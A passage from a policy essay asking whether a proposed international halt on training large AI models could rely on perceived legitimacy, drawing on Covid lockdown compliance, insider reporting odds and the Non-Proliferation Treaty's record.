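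Nagin and Telep are most sceptical that perceived legitimacy affects obedience to laws against theft and violence, because nearly everyone already thinks these acts are wrong, whatever they think of the police. A ban on training large AI models would have no settled moral rule behind it, since engineers would have been well paid and admired for the same work until the day it took effect. Whether they obeyed might therefore depend more on their view of whoever imposed the ban. But if such views take a lifetime to form, a new international agency could not gain much respect in its first six months.

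Covid-19 let researchers study how people responded to sudden, burdensome and unfamiliar rules. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov compared European regions using location data from mobile phones. After governments imposed lockdowns in March 2020, people cut non-essential trips more in regions with more trust in politicians. An international team publishing in the *Lancet* in 2022 compared infection rates in 177 countries and estimated that there would have been about 13% fewer infections worldwide if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government. For trust in other people, the figure was about 40%. These estimates assume that trust caused the difference, although trusting countries also differ in other ways.

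The larger figure for trust in other people suggests that many followed the rules because they expected their neighbours to do the same. In a halt, each government would likewise be reluctant to stop if it expected others to continue. Reliable inspections could reassure governments even if they thought the council's voting rules unfair.

Rule-makers can also lose trust by breaking their own rules. In May 2020 the British press revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles from London during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and her colleagues found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic then fell sharply in England, while people in Scotland and Wales kept confidence in their own governments. The finding concerns confidence more than behaviour, but it suggests a risk for MIRI's draft treaty, which lets the United States and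 China block inspections of their own sites.

### AI researchers and companies

A halt would depend on insiders reporting secret training runs and banned research, especially work that uses too few chips for inspectors to notice, though most insiders wouldn't have to report. The table shows the chance that at least one person reports a secret project in a given year. It uses the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse and assumes that each person decides independently.

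| Chance that each person reports | Project with 20 staff | Project with 200 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% |

In the larger project, raising the share of people who speak up each year from 0.1% to 0.5% more than triples the chance of discovery. A modest increase in legitimacy could therefore greatly improve detection even if it left nearly everyone's behaviour unchanged. The effect is smaller for small projects, and secret projects will need fewer people as AI systems do more of the research. A government would also choose loyal staff, which makes each of them less likely to report the project.

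The findings on policing apply best to AI researchers in countries where they can speak safely. The 1,386 employees who asked for help slowing down together show that some people inside the leading companies already want restraint. They might trust an agency that listened to them, explained its limits and applied the same rules to their competitors. An engineer in a military laboratory who risks prison or death would need much stronger reasons to cooperate.

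When people don't see a rule as legitimate, paying and protecting informants can partly make up for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, whether or not they respect the commission. A halt to AI development could include similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

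Companies need less persuasion than individuals to obey a rule, because a government can fine them, cut off their electricity or arrest their directors. It can therefore make a domestic AI developer obey a training limit that the developer thinks is foolish, but it cannot so easily make the developer volunteer information. A company that regards a rule as an obstacle may also follow its wording while looking for loopholes, which is a serious risk for a research ban as vague as the one in MIRI's draft.

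Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear plant, gave photographs of its weapons work to a British newspaper. Israel kept its weapons and jailed him for 18 years.

### An unequal treaty that most states obey

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the hardest case for the view that states obey only fair rules. It allows nuclear weapons to the five countries that had tested them before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire any and must accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, the five still have their weapons. *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association,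 2026) sums up the other members' main complaint in its title.

Yet nearly every country has joined, and most have complied. The IAEA's governing board has found six non-nuclear members in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Of these, only North Korea built a bomb. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

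Self-interest explains much of this record. Most members had no use for a bomb or could not afford one, and they wanted to be sure that their neighbours would not build one either, so the treaty served them well even though it was unequal. *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (Hossain, 2026) describes non-proliferation as a principle that still unites all but a few states. The treaty may therefore get credit for restraint that many countries would have shown anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted to keep the option of a bomb, never joined.

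Security guarantees explain why some countries that could easily have built a nuclear weapon have not. More than 30 American allies rely on the United States' nuclear weapons for protection, including Germany, Japan and South Korea. In recent polls around 70% of South Koreans have favoured having their own bomb, but their government has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving would risk both the alliance and the country's foreign trade. Coercion also mattered. In the 1970s, American threats to withhold nuclear fuel and military protection helped end the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes.

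The loudest critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have not been the ones to violate it, which suggests that resentment of unfair terms does not cause cheating. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa have long led complaints that the nuclear powers have not disarmed, and all four have kept their promise not to have nuclear weapons. South Africa had already dismantled its own bombs when it joined the treaty in 1991. The violators were mostly dictatorships with powerful enemies or regional ambitions.

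North Korea fits an explanation based on security better than one based on fairness. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found signs that it was hiding plutonium. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. China and Russia, which have permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council, voted for sanctions against it from 2006 to 2017. But having a full say in making the sanctions did not keep Russia willing to enforce them once its interests changed. In 2024, when it was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

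Iran has complained more about unfairness. It points out that the treaty protects peaceful nuclear work and that Israel, which never joined, has nuclear weapons. But its compliance has followed what it could gain. It accepted strict limits in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions, and began to break them in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed and damaged its nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the outside world lost much of its knowledge of the programme. Inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

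### What unfairness has cost the treaty

Perceived fairness seems to have mattered more to attempts to strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than to basic compliance with it. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it. In 1995, more than 100 countries supported making it permanent, enough to win a vote. The nuclear powers still bargained for an agreement without a vote, because a divided result would have weakened the treaty's authority. They accepted a programme that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

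The non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up their best source of pressure, the treaty's expiry date, in exchange for promises they could not enforce. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons does not exist. No country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of this, but many became less willing to accept new duties. After discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA designed an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Brazil declared in 2008 that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Egypt has refused the protocol while Israel remains outside the treaty. Both have other motives, such as protecting commercial secrets or keeping their options open, but the treaty's unfairness gives them a respectable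 reason to refuse.

The treaty's review conferences have also struggled. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the May 2026 meeting ended in deadlock over Iran, and that single regional disputes had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still described divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Members' basic obligations still apply because they do not depend on a successful conference.

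Frustrated governments created an alternative in 2017, when 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. It took effect in 2021. Sommerer and colleagues found a similar reaction among members of the UN climate convention, some of whom set up separate bodies after its legitimacy crisis. The ban treaty's first review conference ended with an agreed text, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). But no nuclear-armed country has joined, so agreement among the members does not remove any warheads. None of the ban treaty's members has left the older treaty in protest.

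Under MIRI's proposed AI halt, the founding states would have to stop too, so the main duty would be more equal than in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The right to decide would be less equal, because non-nuclear states helped negotiate the 1968 treaty and can block a declaration at a review conference. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that states will accept unequal duties, but weaker evidence that they will accept having no vote.

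Most countries in the nuclear treaty also gave up a weapon they did not want, whereas many governments do want more capable AI. The treaty's central promise has stayed the same since 1968, while a halt might have to lower its training limits every few months, which is the kind of change the treaty has had most trouble making. MIRI's draft lets the two founders bind all members without their consent, but members could still respond to a new limit by delaying inspections or leaving.

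### Which enforcement needs willing cooperation

Whether people better obey rules they see as legitimate depends on how the rules are enforced, and the people whose cooperation matters are often not the ones who might break the rules. The table gives a judgement for each method of enforcement.

| Method | Whose willing cooperation it needs | What could secure that cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying on computer networks | Almost nobody outside the enforcing country | – |
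| Sabotage or air strikes | Sometimes allies, for bases or airspace | Shared fear of the target |
| Refusing to sell chips and chip-making machines | A few supplier countries | A vote, payment or pressure |
| Economic sanctions | The target's main trading partners | Shared interests, and perhaps a say in the decision |
| Regular inspections | The inspected government | Benefits, fear of penalties and protection for its secrets |
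| Reports by insiders | A few people in each project | Belief in the rule, rewards and safety |
| Repeatedly tightening the rules | Most members | A say in changes, and founders who keep their promises |

A few powerful states can therefore watch large data centres, withhold chips and destroy buildings without persuading the target that they have a right to. As the clusters needed to build dangerous AI shrink and chips spread, enforcement will depend more on inspectors, informants and governments that agree to tighter limits.

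Legitimacy is only one way to get cooperation, and the evidence that it influences governments is much weaker than the evidence that interests and security do. It would be most useful where inspectors cannot see what is happening and financial incentives are hard to apply, such as inside a small research group. The founders' early methods could also make later cooperation harder to get. After an air strike, for example, the surviving engineers may be the only people who know where the remaining chips are, and they will have less reason to tell an inspector.
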